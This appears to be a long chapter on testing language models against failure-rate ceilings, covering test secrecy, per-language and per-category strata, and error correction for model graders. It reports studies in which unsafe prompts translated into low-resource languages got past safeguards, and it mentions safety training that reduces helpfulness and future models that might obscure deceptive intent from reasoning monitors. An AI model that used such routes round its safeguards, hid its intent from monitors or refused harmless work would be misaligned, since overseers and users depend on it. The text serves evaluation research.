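Keeping test questions secret protects well against contamination but much less against selection. A developer who may submit ten variants and publish only the best score gains the same two points whether or not the questions are secret. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that leaderboards publish every result and limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognising a test, because an unpublished question can look as artificial as a published one. Replaying real conversations is a more promising way to prevent such recognition.

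Test data is also harder to keep secret for language models than for perception systems. A tester can run a pedestrian detector on their own computer, but many language models run only on their developer's servers, so the tester has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. After the first test, the questions stay secret only if the developer does not keep them or train on them.

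Testers can avoid this by writing new questions. OpenAI built a security test for GPT-6 Astra from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, because exposure to older ones might have affected the scores. The model's system card also identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. Questions newer than the model's training data don't need to be secret for a first test, but testers must replace them for the next model.

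Outsiders cannot check a hidden test for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists raises this objection to the executive order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Coding benchmarks suggest this worry is justified. Three experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but a later audit still found dozens of flawed ones. OpenAI could examine SWE-Bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. Scale, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, also developed DualChem, whose questions outside chemists cannot inspect in the same way.

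The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with secure facilities assess the classified benchmark, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but it would give someone with no stake in the result a chance to find errors. Most other tests need much less secrecy. A tester can publish the reference distribution, the failure criterion, the ceiling and the confidence level, and hide only the items drawn for the next test.

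Some optimisation for a test is useful. If testers draw new items from the distribution of actual use and apply the right failure criterion, and if the model behaves as it would in use, the only dependable way to score better is to fail less often. For example, a team that trains a car's pedestrian detector intensively on pedestrians in the conditions where the car will drive is making the kind of improvement the requirement is meant to encourage.

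OpenAI reports such a case with a model that worked on long tasks inside the company. After several incidents, OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built tests from the observed failures. Better results on those tests led to safer behaviour when the model returned to use. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the tests came from the same kind of work the model went on to do.

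A company that uses a model only to sort incoming mail can test it on a new sample of mail every month, so it need not worry about how hard the supplier trains for that test. This argument does not extend to a general safety score, because a developer who trains for a safety benchmark may only be teaching the model to refuse the kinds of requests that benchmark authors write.

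## Averages that hide languages and kinds of task

A limit on the average failure rate allows most failures to fall on one small group of users, so a developer can test honestly on a fresh sample of actual use and still approve a model that serves that group badly.

To see how much room this leaves, divide the inputs into strata, which are parts such as languages or kinds of request. If stratum *i* has a share *wᵢ* of the traffic and a failure rate *rᵢ*, then

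overall failure rate = Σ *wᵢ* · *rᵢ*, over all strata *i*

Take an invented chatbot that must fail on at most 0.5% of requests.

| Stratum | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Contribution to the total | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% | 32% |
| Other languages | 5% | 4% | 0.200% | 68% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.295% | 100% |

The chatbot passes easily, yet two thirds of its failures fall on the 5% of its traffic that isn't in English. People who write in other languages are 40 times as likely to get a bad answer as those who write in English. The chatbot would still pass if it failed on 8.1% of non-English requests. In general, a group of requests that makes up a share *w* of the traffic can have a failure rate of up to *p*/*w* before it alone breaks a ceiling of *p*. With a ceiling of 0.5%, the chatbot could therefore fail on every request in a language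 with less than 0.5% of the traffic without those failures alone breaking the ceiling.

### Safety outside English

The first measurements found larger gaps than the one in this example. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. A year later, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to produce harmful content, even when the user was not trying to get it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports both figures in its review of earlier work.

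For many leading models, the gap on such tests has since almost disappeared. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated Deng's MultiJail test on 13 newer models. The models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and to 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. For nine of the 13, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. It was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open-weight model.

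Lee and colleagues report that the overall difference of 2.3 points is not significant (*p* = 0.24). If their test had counted each of the 81,900 answers separately, the difference would be more than six standard errors from zero, so the test must have used far fewer units. They also write that every leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is within one point, but their own figures put Gemini 3 Pro outside that range. Still, gaps of a point or two are tiny compared with those of 2023. More serious limitations are that MultiJail has been public for years, so developers may have trained on it, and that it includes only three low-resource languages.

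Results look worse for smaller models and for languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1-8B on the same 75 prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across those five. The samples are small, and by the zero-failure rule even the English result is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.9%. Software did the translating and labelling. The highest rate, 24% for one type of prompt in Yoruba, comes from six answers labelled unsafe that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

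*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages. The share of answers judged safe varied by more than 17% between languages, and the verdicts agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If agreement means the same verdict in all 12 languages, the 12.8% figure could arise even if each language departed from the usual verdict only about one time in six.

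*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) investigates why protection fails to carry over from English to other languages. The researchers looked inside models for the pattern of activity that accompanies a refusal in English. For harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, less than 10% of that signal remained in most combinations of language and model. This measurement can't be converted into a failure rate, but it is a reason to doubt that results for well-tested languages extend to untested ones.

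A low rate of harmful answers is also not enough for users, since a model could achieve it by refusing everything. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured both harmfulness and helpfulness in English and five other languages. To measure helpfulness, they gave harmless questions that sound sensitive to four open-weight models and to copies of those models with the ability to refuse removed. Another model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. The more often it picked the altered copy's answer, the more the safety training had reduced helpfulness. Because both versions are about equally capable in each language, the comparison separates the effect of safety training from general weakness in Korean or Thai.

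Most of the non-English results showed both weaker protection and a larger loss of helpfulness. Refusals explained only part of that loss. On two of the three question sets, the original models refused barely more often than the copies, but their answers were less complete or less usable. Each language therefore needs at least two ceilings, one for harmful answers and one for unhelpful answers to harmless questions.

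### Accuracy outside English

*HealMed* (2026) contains 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, and two medical experts checked every translation. On the questions with fixed answers, the average accuracy of 14 models was 2 to 4 points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 in Zulu.

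Two of the models had nearly the same average over the nine languages. The averages for each group of languages can be calculated from the published gaps.

| | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| All nine languages | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 73.9% | 68.5% |
| Thai, Swahili and Zulu | 47.1% | 58.8% |

Qwen is the better choice if fewer than about 32% of a buyer's questions come from the three lower-resource languages, and Gemma is better above that. The two models tie on the benchmark because a third of its languages happen to be lower-resource, so a buyer who required 65% would treat them as equal.

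The five proprietary models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better, with gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points between the two groups of languages. For accuracy as for safety, the size of the problem now depends heavily on the model. The problem persists for African languages in general. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compares several models on seven tasks in 14 African languages, and every model did better in English than on average in the African languages. Zulu and Hausa were in the middle of the range, while Wolof was among the weakest. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) also reports that all models did worse in native languages than in English on every benchmark, with large drops for open-weight models.

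Published averages often hide such differences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average score of 94.0% on Global MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. The model may well be good at all of them, but the average would also be 94.0% if it scored 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other.

### Bad translations and uneven graders

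A low score in a language does not always mean that the model is weak in it. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined a standard set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English but only 80.0% in French, a surprisingly low score for a language with so much training text.

Much of the gap came from the marking program. It read "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French or German, as 2. Accepting local number formats raised the French score by 10 points. Translation errors accounted for another 8.4. In one German problem, "how many girls are not in the girl scout" had been translated as a question about how many are. After the corrections, the gap between English and French was 1.2 points, or three questions.

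However, the correction method favours this result. When most strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had a model translate it again, then repeated this or reworded the original until models could solve it. A correctly translated question that was harder for models in Telugu might therefore have been edited until it was easy. The procedure was less likely to remove difficulties for weaker models, and one of them, GPT OSS 20B, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English.

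HealMed kept its original machine translations, so the gap in each language can be compared with the effect of translation. Expert revision of those translations changed measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. The Thai gap of 5.9 points is about as large as the translation effect, so a test that used raw machine translation would provide little evidence about it. The Zulu gap is five times as large as the translation effect and is clearly real.

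Translation can also make a model look safer. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues gave 14 models harmful requests wrapped in tricks such as role play. The answers were about 10 points less harmful in Korean than in English on a 100-point scale. When the researchers removed the tricks, the difference became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Korean therefore looked safer partly because tricks written for English worked less well in it.

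Graders' agreement with human annotators also varies between languages. National AI safety institutes and similar bodies examined this in a joint test of two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used as a grader disagreed with human annotators 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, and less than 5% in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was that the grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

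In HealMed, the grader erred in the other direction, giving Japanese answers an average of 3.93 on a five-point scale, while medical experts gave them 4.68. For Thai, the two averages were almost identical, at 3.85 and 3.84. By the grader's scores, the models were about equally good in both languages, but the experts rated the Japanese answers much higher. Differences in the experts' strictness may account for some of this, since different experts rated each language and only 45 answers were rated in each. A correction for grader error has to use human labels from the language in question, since a grader that is reliable in Thai may not be reliable in Japanese.

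A safety test might also count a nonsensical answer as a success if it reveals nothing private. In the joint test, one model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, and it drifted into English and wrote about Reykjavik and the actress Reese Witherspoon. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) raises the same concern about open-ended safety tests in languages that models can barely use. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for some of these cases. A requirement has to state whether they count as failures, because otherwise a model could pass in Telugu by being incoherent.

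### One weak category in a good score

Failure rates can vary as much between kinds of request as between languages. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the appendix to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an example from 2026. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, but it failed more than 25% of the time on requests about illegal and controlled substances. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed less than 5% of the time on those requests.

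The summary does not include the weight of each category. Anthropic's later tests covered 16 policy areas. If the overall failure rate of 2.2% were an average of 16 equally weighted categories, a 25% failure rate in one would contribute 1.6 points, and the average failure rate in the other 15 would be only about 0.7%.

Differences between the seven tested languages were minimal. A tester who had broken the results down by language alone would have found nothing wrong.

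Illegal substances were still the main weak spot in September. When tested without product instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of requests, against 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall to this category. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on child safety. Anthropic grades these tests strictly, and many of the answers marked as failures discouraged drug use but included practical detail, such as how to make an injection safer. Whether such answers are failures is debatable, but a buyer can't judge that without knowing which category the failures are in.

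The overall figure of 94.67% covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. A provider of addiction counselling would want to know about different combinations than a provider of homework help.

### A ceiling for every stratum

The obvious remedy is to require every stratum to meet the ceiling separately. The invented chatbot would then fail, as it should, because its 4% rate is eight times the permitted one.

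Setting a separate failure-rate ceiling for each language and kind of task requires many more tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.5% takes 598 tests without a failure. That is enough for one overall ceiling, but 20 languages and 10 categories of request make 200 combinations, and testing them all takes 119,600 tests. Separate ceilings for harmful and unhelpful answers double this number, because the two need different prompts.

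Running a model 120,000 times is easy, but writing natural prompts and checking the grader in 20 languages takes a lot of work. The nine public bodies in the joint exercise translated a little over 6,000 prompts, about a twentieth of the number needed here. Benchmarks that look large also have few tasks in each group once they are divided. Lee and colleagues have 1,235 tasks, but for one of their four risk domains only about 35 per model allow a direct comparison between languages, and they call results at that level exploratory. Even if a model passed all 35, that would only rule out failure rates above 8.2%.

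How much confidence each cell needs depends on what the developer wants to claim. If the model is approved only when all 200 cells pass, 598 clean tests per cell are enough. A model with a bad cell would then be approved at most one time in twenty, whatever happens in the other cells. If the developer instead wants to publish a list of the cells that passed, the cells must share the 5% error allowance, like the ten equal variants of one model. Each cell gets 0.05/200, or 0.025%, which takes 1,655 clean tests per cell and 331,000 in total. Lee and colleagues applied the same correction, known as the Bonferroni correction, to an effect they had tested in 14 models, and the number of significant results fell from three to two.

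The zero-failure rule is already hard for good models to pass, and it becomes much harder with 200 cells. A model that fails on 0.1% of inputs in every cell, a fifth of the allowed rate, would still fail at least once in about 90 of them. To have a 95% chance of no failures in any cell, its failure rate would have to be about one in 2.3 million. A workable plan must therefore allow some failures and run more tests per cell.

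Testing languages and categories separately would take far fewer tests than testing every combination. If 11,960 tests are spread evenly over the 200 combinations of language and category, every language gets 598 and every category 1,196. But each result would still be an average. A category that makes up a tenth of the requests in Swahili could fail at 4%, and Swahili as a whole would still be at 0.49% if the rest failed at 0.1%. The joint exercise suggests that such combinations are common. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models responded acceptably to only about half of the attempts to talk it out of its rules, although the models' averages were 85.1% and 73.7%.

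A developer can also reduce the number of tests by raising the error limit for some languages and tasks. A limit of 1% requires 299 tests without an error instead of 598, and it may be reasonable for wrong film recommendations in a language with few users. It would be hard to justify for wrong doses, because the harm to a patient is the same however few people speak the patient's language.

### Who draws up the list

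SMIRK's developers could list their strata because their simulator contained eight human figures. For a language model, someone has to decide which differences between users matter, and convenience often determines the choice. The institutes in the joint exercise chose languages their own staff spoke fluently. Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover seven widely spoken languages, so a ceiling on the failure rate in each of them would not protect anyone who writes in Swahili.

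How languages are grouped can decide whether a system meets a requirement. HealMed puts Thai, Swahili and Zulu in one lower-resource group, whose average loss compared with English is 16.7 points. That would satisfy a requirement that no group lose more than 20 points, even though Zulu loses 28.9.

Even a single language may be too broad a category to average over. Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers, who live under several legal systems. The Canadian team in the joint exercise judged answers from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer did so, because the prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, on which Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

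Developers know their traffic best but have an interest in passing, while buyers know which of their users would suffer most from a failure. It makes sense for the two to agree on the strata in a contract before testing. Among 200 cells, some will look bad by chance, and a party that is allowed to change the strata afterwards can usually find a division that suits it.

No agreement can list every stratum, because any property of a request can define one, including its topic, dialect, spelling or the age of the person who wrote it. Twenty yes-or-no properties give more than a million combinations, which would take over 600 million tests. If the developer keeps dividing until each stratum is a single input, a ceiling on each becomes a worst-case requirement. The developer has to stop before then and accept an average. Everything unlisted can go into a remainder with its own ceiling, but the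 remainder is also an average and can hide a small group as easily as the total can.

Testers find new strata as they learn where models fail. Anthropic's tests had no category for illegal substances until Mythos Preview. Without that category, the model would have scored about 99.4%, assuming 16 equal categories.

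## Deciding what counts as a failure when a model does the grading

The third premise behind a perception target is that somebody can decide whether each output is a failure. This usually holds for detecting pedestrians and no-entry signs. But language models produce advice, summaries and refusals, and competent people disagree about whether a given piece of advice was good. There are also far too many outputs for people to read, so developers mostly have another model grade them, and that model also makes mistakes.

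### Using people as the yardstick

Engineers can avoid defining the right answer by using human performance as the standard. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) require that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it must not affect a vision component's decisions. To find out which changes people tolerate, the researchers altered photographs in eight ways, such as adding frost or blur, and showed them for 200 milliseconds each to about 2,000 participants, who said whether the picture contained a car. The researchers measured each alteration on a scale from 0 (invisible) to 1 and looked for the point where participants' accuracy dropped significantly. For frost, this was 0.84, so frost of up to 0.84 must not reduce the component's accuracy.

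A second version of the requirement compares the component's answers before and after the change, so it needs no correct labels at all.

Neither version requires the component to be as good as a person. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a classifier passes when it gets a third of the original images and a third of the altered ones right. The thresholds are also valid only for one distribution of images. On a second collection, with much lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61.

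The version without labels carries over to text quite well. If rewording a question would not change a qualified person's answer, it should not change the model's. But a model that gives the same bad advice however the question is worded would meet this requirement, so a buyer will also want the advice to be as good as a qualified person's, which is harder to test. Hu and colleagues could score their participants because they already knew which pictures contained cars. Scoring a psychiatrist's advice requires other psychiatrists, who may disagree.

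In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies to invented mental health messages, using the same rubric (a written scoring guide), which they had practised applying. Their agreement on the rubric's eight factors ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong verdict matters most. The disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One psychiatrist consistently rated replies lower than another did, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and interviews showed that each had a coherent approach: one put safety first, one put keeping the patient engaged first, and one stressed cultural context. Three raters are too few to show how common each approach is, but their ratings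 show that a model could meet a ceiling on failures by one psychiatrist's standard and miss it by another's. An average of the three may describe a standard that none of them holds.

### Agreeing with experts as often as experts agree

A more modest requirement is that a model's judgements match an expert's as often as another expert's would. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compare these rates of agreement on one task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other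 researchers.

That estimate is a little indirect because, for many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues used scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Each model's result has a margin of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but Fable 5 is clearly behind the researchers.

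Some of the models' errors are ones that no human panel would make. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. By implication, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

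The human figures are a bigger problem for writing a requirement. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with each other on 53% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from coin flips. After discussion, they agreed on 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only among the 65 of 353 judgements about which researchers were strongly confident after discussion. A requirement based on human performance is therefore demanding only where experts agree, and someone has to identify those cases first. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. More time might well have raised agreement, but it would also have made the labels more expensive.

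### When both verdicts are reasonable

Graders usually have to answer yes or no even when either answer would be defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call such rating tasks indeterminate in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). Suppose that 20 of 1,000 replies are plainly toxic and another 50 could reasonably go either way. The failure rate is 2% if the failure criterion excludes those 50 and 7% if it includes them, so a 5% ceiling has no definite meaning until the criterion specifies how to count them.

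Raters who must choose a single label can't show that they find a reply borderline. If people tend to label the doubtful replies toxic and a model grader tends to label them harmless, the two will seem to disagree about 50 replies that both would mark as borderline if given the option. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as graders of toxicity. When they used the usual procedure and picked the grader that best matched a single human label per item, it performed 34% worse than the one they picked by allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest asking raters to mark every answer they find reasonable, and then fixing a cutoff, such as counting a reply as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label. The choice of cutoff is a policy decision, so the requirement should state the cutoff alongside the ceiling.

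### The arithmetic of a fallible grader

Now suppose that the criterion is settled and every output really is either a failure or not. A model grader will still misjudge some outputs. Two numbers describe its accuracy: sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is *p*, then

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

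If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the observed failure rate is 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.01089, or 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. The excess comes from false positives, since in 100,000 outputs the grader would flag, on average, 90 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
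|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged outputs, or about 8%, are real failures. Even a model that never failed would have an observed failure rate of 1%, so no model could meet a ceiling of 0.1% on the raw figures. Progress would also be hard to see, because halving the true rate would lower the observed rate only from 1.09% to 1.04%.

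When failures are common, the same grader underestimates their rate instead. If the true rate is 30%, it reports 27.7%, because missed failures outnumber false alarms. The two errors cancel out at a true rate of about 9%.

If the grader's error rates are known, one can solve the equation for *p*:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.00089 / 0.89, or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulations, the confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

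In practice, the error rates have to be estimated from outputs that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Let *o* be the observed rate on *n* graded outputs, and let people label *m*₁ failures and *m*₀ acceptable outputs to measure sensitivity (*Se*) and specificity (*Sp*). The variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

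When failures are rare, *p*² is tiny and (1 − *p*)² is nearly 1, so almost all the added uncertainty comes from the specificity. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the example, in percentage points around the true rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Human labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks 100,000 outputs, error rates known exactly | none | ±0.07 |
| Grader marks 100,000 outputs, error rates estimated from 1,000 acceptable outputs and 100 failures | 1,100 | ±0.70 |
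| People label random outputs, no grader | 1,100 | ±0.19 |

Uncertainty about the grader widens the interval almost tenfold, so the result is consistent with a rate of zero, 0.1% or 0.7%. The same number of human labels gives a much narrower interval if people label random outputs without using the grader. To reduce the corrected margin to ±0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 100,000 acceptable outputs, compared with about 3,800 random outputs if they did all the grading themselves.

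The same problem arises beyond this example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the range of true rates in which a corrected grader beats human labelling alone. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, that range is about 17% to 83%, and even if both are 99%, the true rate must be above about 1%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven graders they examined was accurate enough at any true rate, although one qualified on an easier benchmark. Other estimators make better use of the human labels, but with this grader and failures this rare, even an ideal combination of human and grader labels would reduce the human labelling needed by only about 7%.

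So model graders are most useful for estimating common failures, and least useful for confirming the strict ceilings that safety requirements tend to have.

### How accurate the graders are

A specificity of 99% is also optimistic compared with some published checks. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making models that process speech safer, compared its grader with human labels on 500 replies and found that the two agreed on 90.8% of them. The grader caught 183 of 186 unsafe replies, a sensitivity of 98.4%, but it also flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86.3%. With those error rates, a true failure rate of 0.1% would appear as 13.8%. The grader would presumably do better on ordinary conversation, because its false alarms came from safe replies about dangerous subjects. Its specificity depends on the mix of outputs it grades, just as a model's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs.

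The SARSteer paper treats its results as upper bounds because its grader mostly errs towards caution. Other graders err in the opposite direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, three of the graders missed violations more often than they flagged compliant replies. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by up to twenty to one, and adding a few examples to its instructions reduced this to about five to one. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) likewise reports that graders broadly followed human ratings of 1,000 conversations but scored too generously. Treating a grader's figure as an upper or lower bound therefore requires checking that grader on that task.

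Two graders can also disagree about most of the replies they judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the same replies. The verdicts were fairly consistent for violence and crime, but much less so for advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the 300 English advice replies as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. GPT-4o mini gave them all the same verdict, evidently "safe". The failure rate of the model that wrote the replies was thus either zero or more than half, depending on the grader. The disagreement reflects an unsettled criterion more than a measurement error, because the graders were told to judge whether a reply was safe but not whether financial advice from a model can be safe.

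Wording also affects graders' verdicts. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the advice into five other languages, Haiku's safety verdicts matched across languages in only 80% of comparisons. By the standard Hu and colleagues set for vision, a grader fails if its verdict changes when the meaning does not. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels, found that safety graders' accuracy falls towards chance on outputs unlike those used to validate them. It also cites an earlier experiment in which an apology at the start of an answer shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%.

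GPT-4o mini had written the replies that it judged so leniently, but Llama and Gemma graders were also lenient, so a preference for its own work may not fully explain the result. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that claims of self-preference need a baseline. A model that prefers its own wrong answer may find the question too hard to judge, so the fair test is whether it prefers its own bad answers more than equally bad answers from a comparable model. Some of the bias seems to remain under this kind of check. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one study that adjusted for quality and still found graders favouring models from their own family, and another that found the same preference when graders followed a rubric.

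The correction assumes that the grader is equally accurate on every model's outputs. Favouritism is one way this assumption can fail, and such failures are worse for comparisons than for single rates. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which a grader recognises 90% of the old system's good answers but only 87% of the new system's. The new system gives good answers 65% of the time, against 63% for the old one, but the grader scores it a quarter of a percentage point worse.

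Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. A grader's *J* is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so a perfect grader has a *J* of 1 and random guessing has a *J* of 0. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 when it graded answers from one small model and 0.09 when it graded another's. Applying one model's correction to both led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The correction also divides by *J*, so the lower *J* is, the more it magnifies errors in the estimate. A grader that is right 60% of the time on both passing and failing outputs has a *J* of 0.2, which magnifies errors fivefold. Fable 5's overall accuracy on TASTE was 60%.

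Fiedler recommends that evaluators report *J* separately for each model they compare. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations either treat the grader's output as correct or adjust it by rules of thumb.

### The same grader before and after release

For OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 with fixed instructions to grade both the simulated replies and the real ones after release. That was the right choice for testing the simulation, because changing the grader would have added differences unrelated to the simulation. But it also means that agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the grader is accurate. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts, both rates will be half of what they should be and will agree just as well. Williams and colleagues state that their rates refer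 to the outputs of fixed measurement procedures, which they have validated but which may be imperfect.

The low rates do show that the grader rarely raises false alarms. It flagged extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. That figure includes any false alarms, so there cannot have been many more than about 5 per 100,000, which implies a specificity above 99.99%. This is far higher than in the examples above, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with extremism.

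However, a low observed rate doesn't show how many extremist replies the grader missed. The true rate is at most about 5 per 100,000 if the grader catches nine tenths of them, but could be 46 if it catches only one tenth. In that case, OpenAI could set a ceiling of 10 per 100,000 and observe rates below it both in simulation and after release, even though the model's true rate was more than four times the ceiling.

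The grader's sensitivity may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's graders look for deception in the model's written reasoning, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. The forecast and the outcome would both make such a model look more honest than it is, so comparing them would not reveal the missed deception.

### Checkable tasks, rubrics and audits

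The simplest response is to prefer tasks where a program can check the result, such as code that must pass tests or sums with one right answer. This avoids disputes about what counts as good, but the program can still grade wrongly, as the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and the program that misread French numbers showed. The grader equation applies to these programs too, although a faulty test is easier to find and fix than a model's bias toward apologetic answers. Most requests to a chatbot also have no answer that a program can check.

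With a detailed rubric, graders can agree well even on conversations about suicide, the subject on which Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists disagreed most. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, and they were unanimous on 75% of the 450 ratings. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between a model grader using the same form and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81.

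The studies' different statistics are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A more plausible reason is that the clinicians filled in a form with 30 items about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts when it should have, rather than scoring general qualities on a five-point scale. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also obtained substantial human agreement using criteria developed by clinicians, for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. In that study, a single model grader did slightly better than a panel of several, so adding graders is not an obvious substitute for a good rubric.

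With a rubric of this kind, everyone applies the same approach, but that does not show that the psychiatrists' other approaches were mistaken. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study also all worked for Spring Health, which developed the rubric, and had trained together. Still, a requirement needs this kind of decision. SMIRK's team also had to choose a convention for how well a predicted box must fit a pedestrian before it could count errors. Experts who dislike a rubric can argue about it once, in public and before the test, instead of over every reply.

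The remaining problem is the grader's own mistakes, which people can address by checking a well-chosen sample of outputs. In the example with 100,000 outputs, people who read all 1,089 flagged ones would find the 90 real failures and discard the false alarms. They would know that at least 0.09% of the 100,000 outputs were failures. They would learn far less by using the same number of labels to estimate the grader's specificity.

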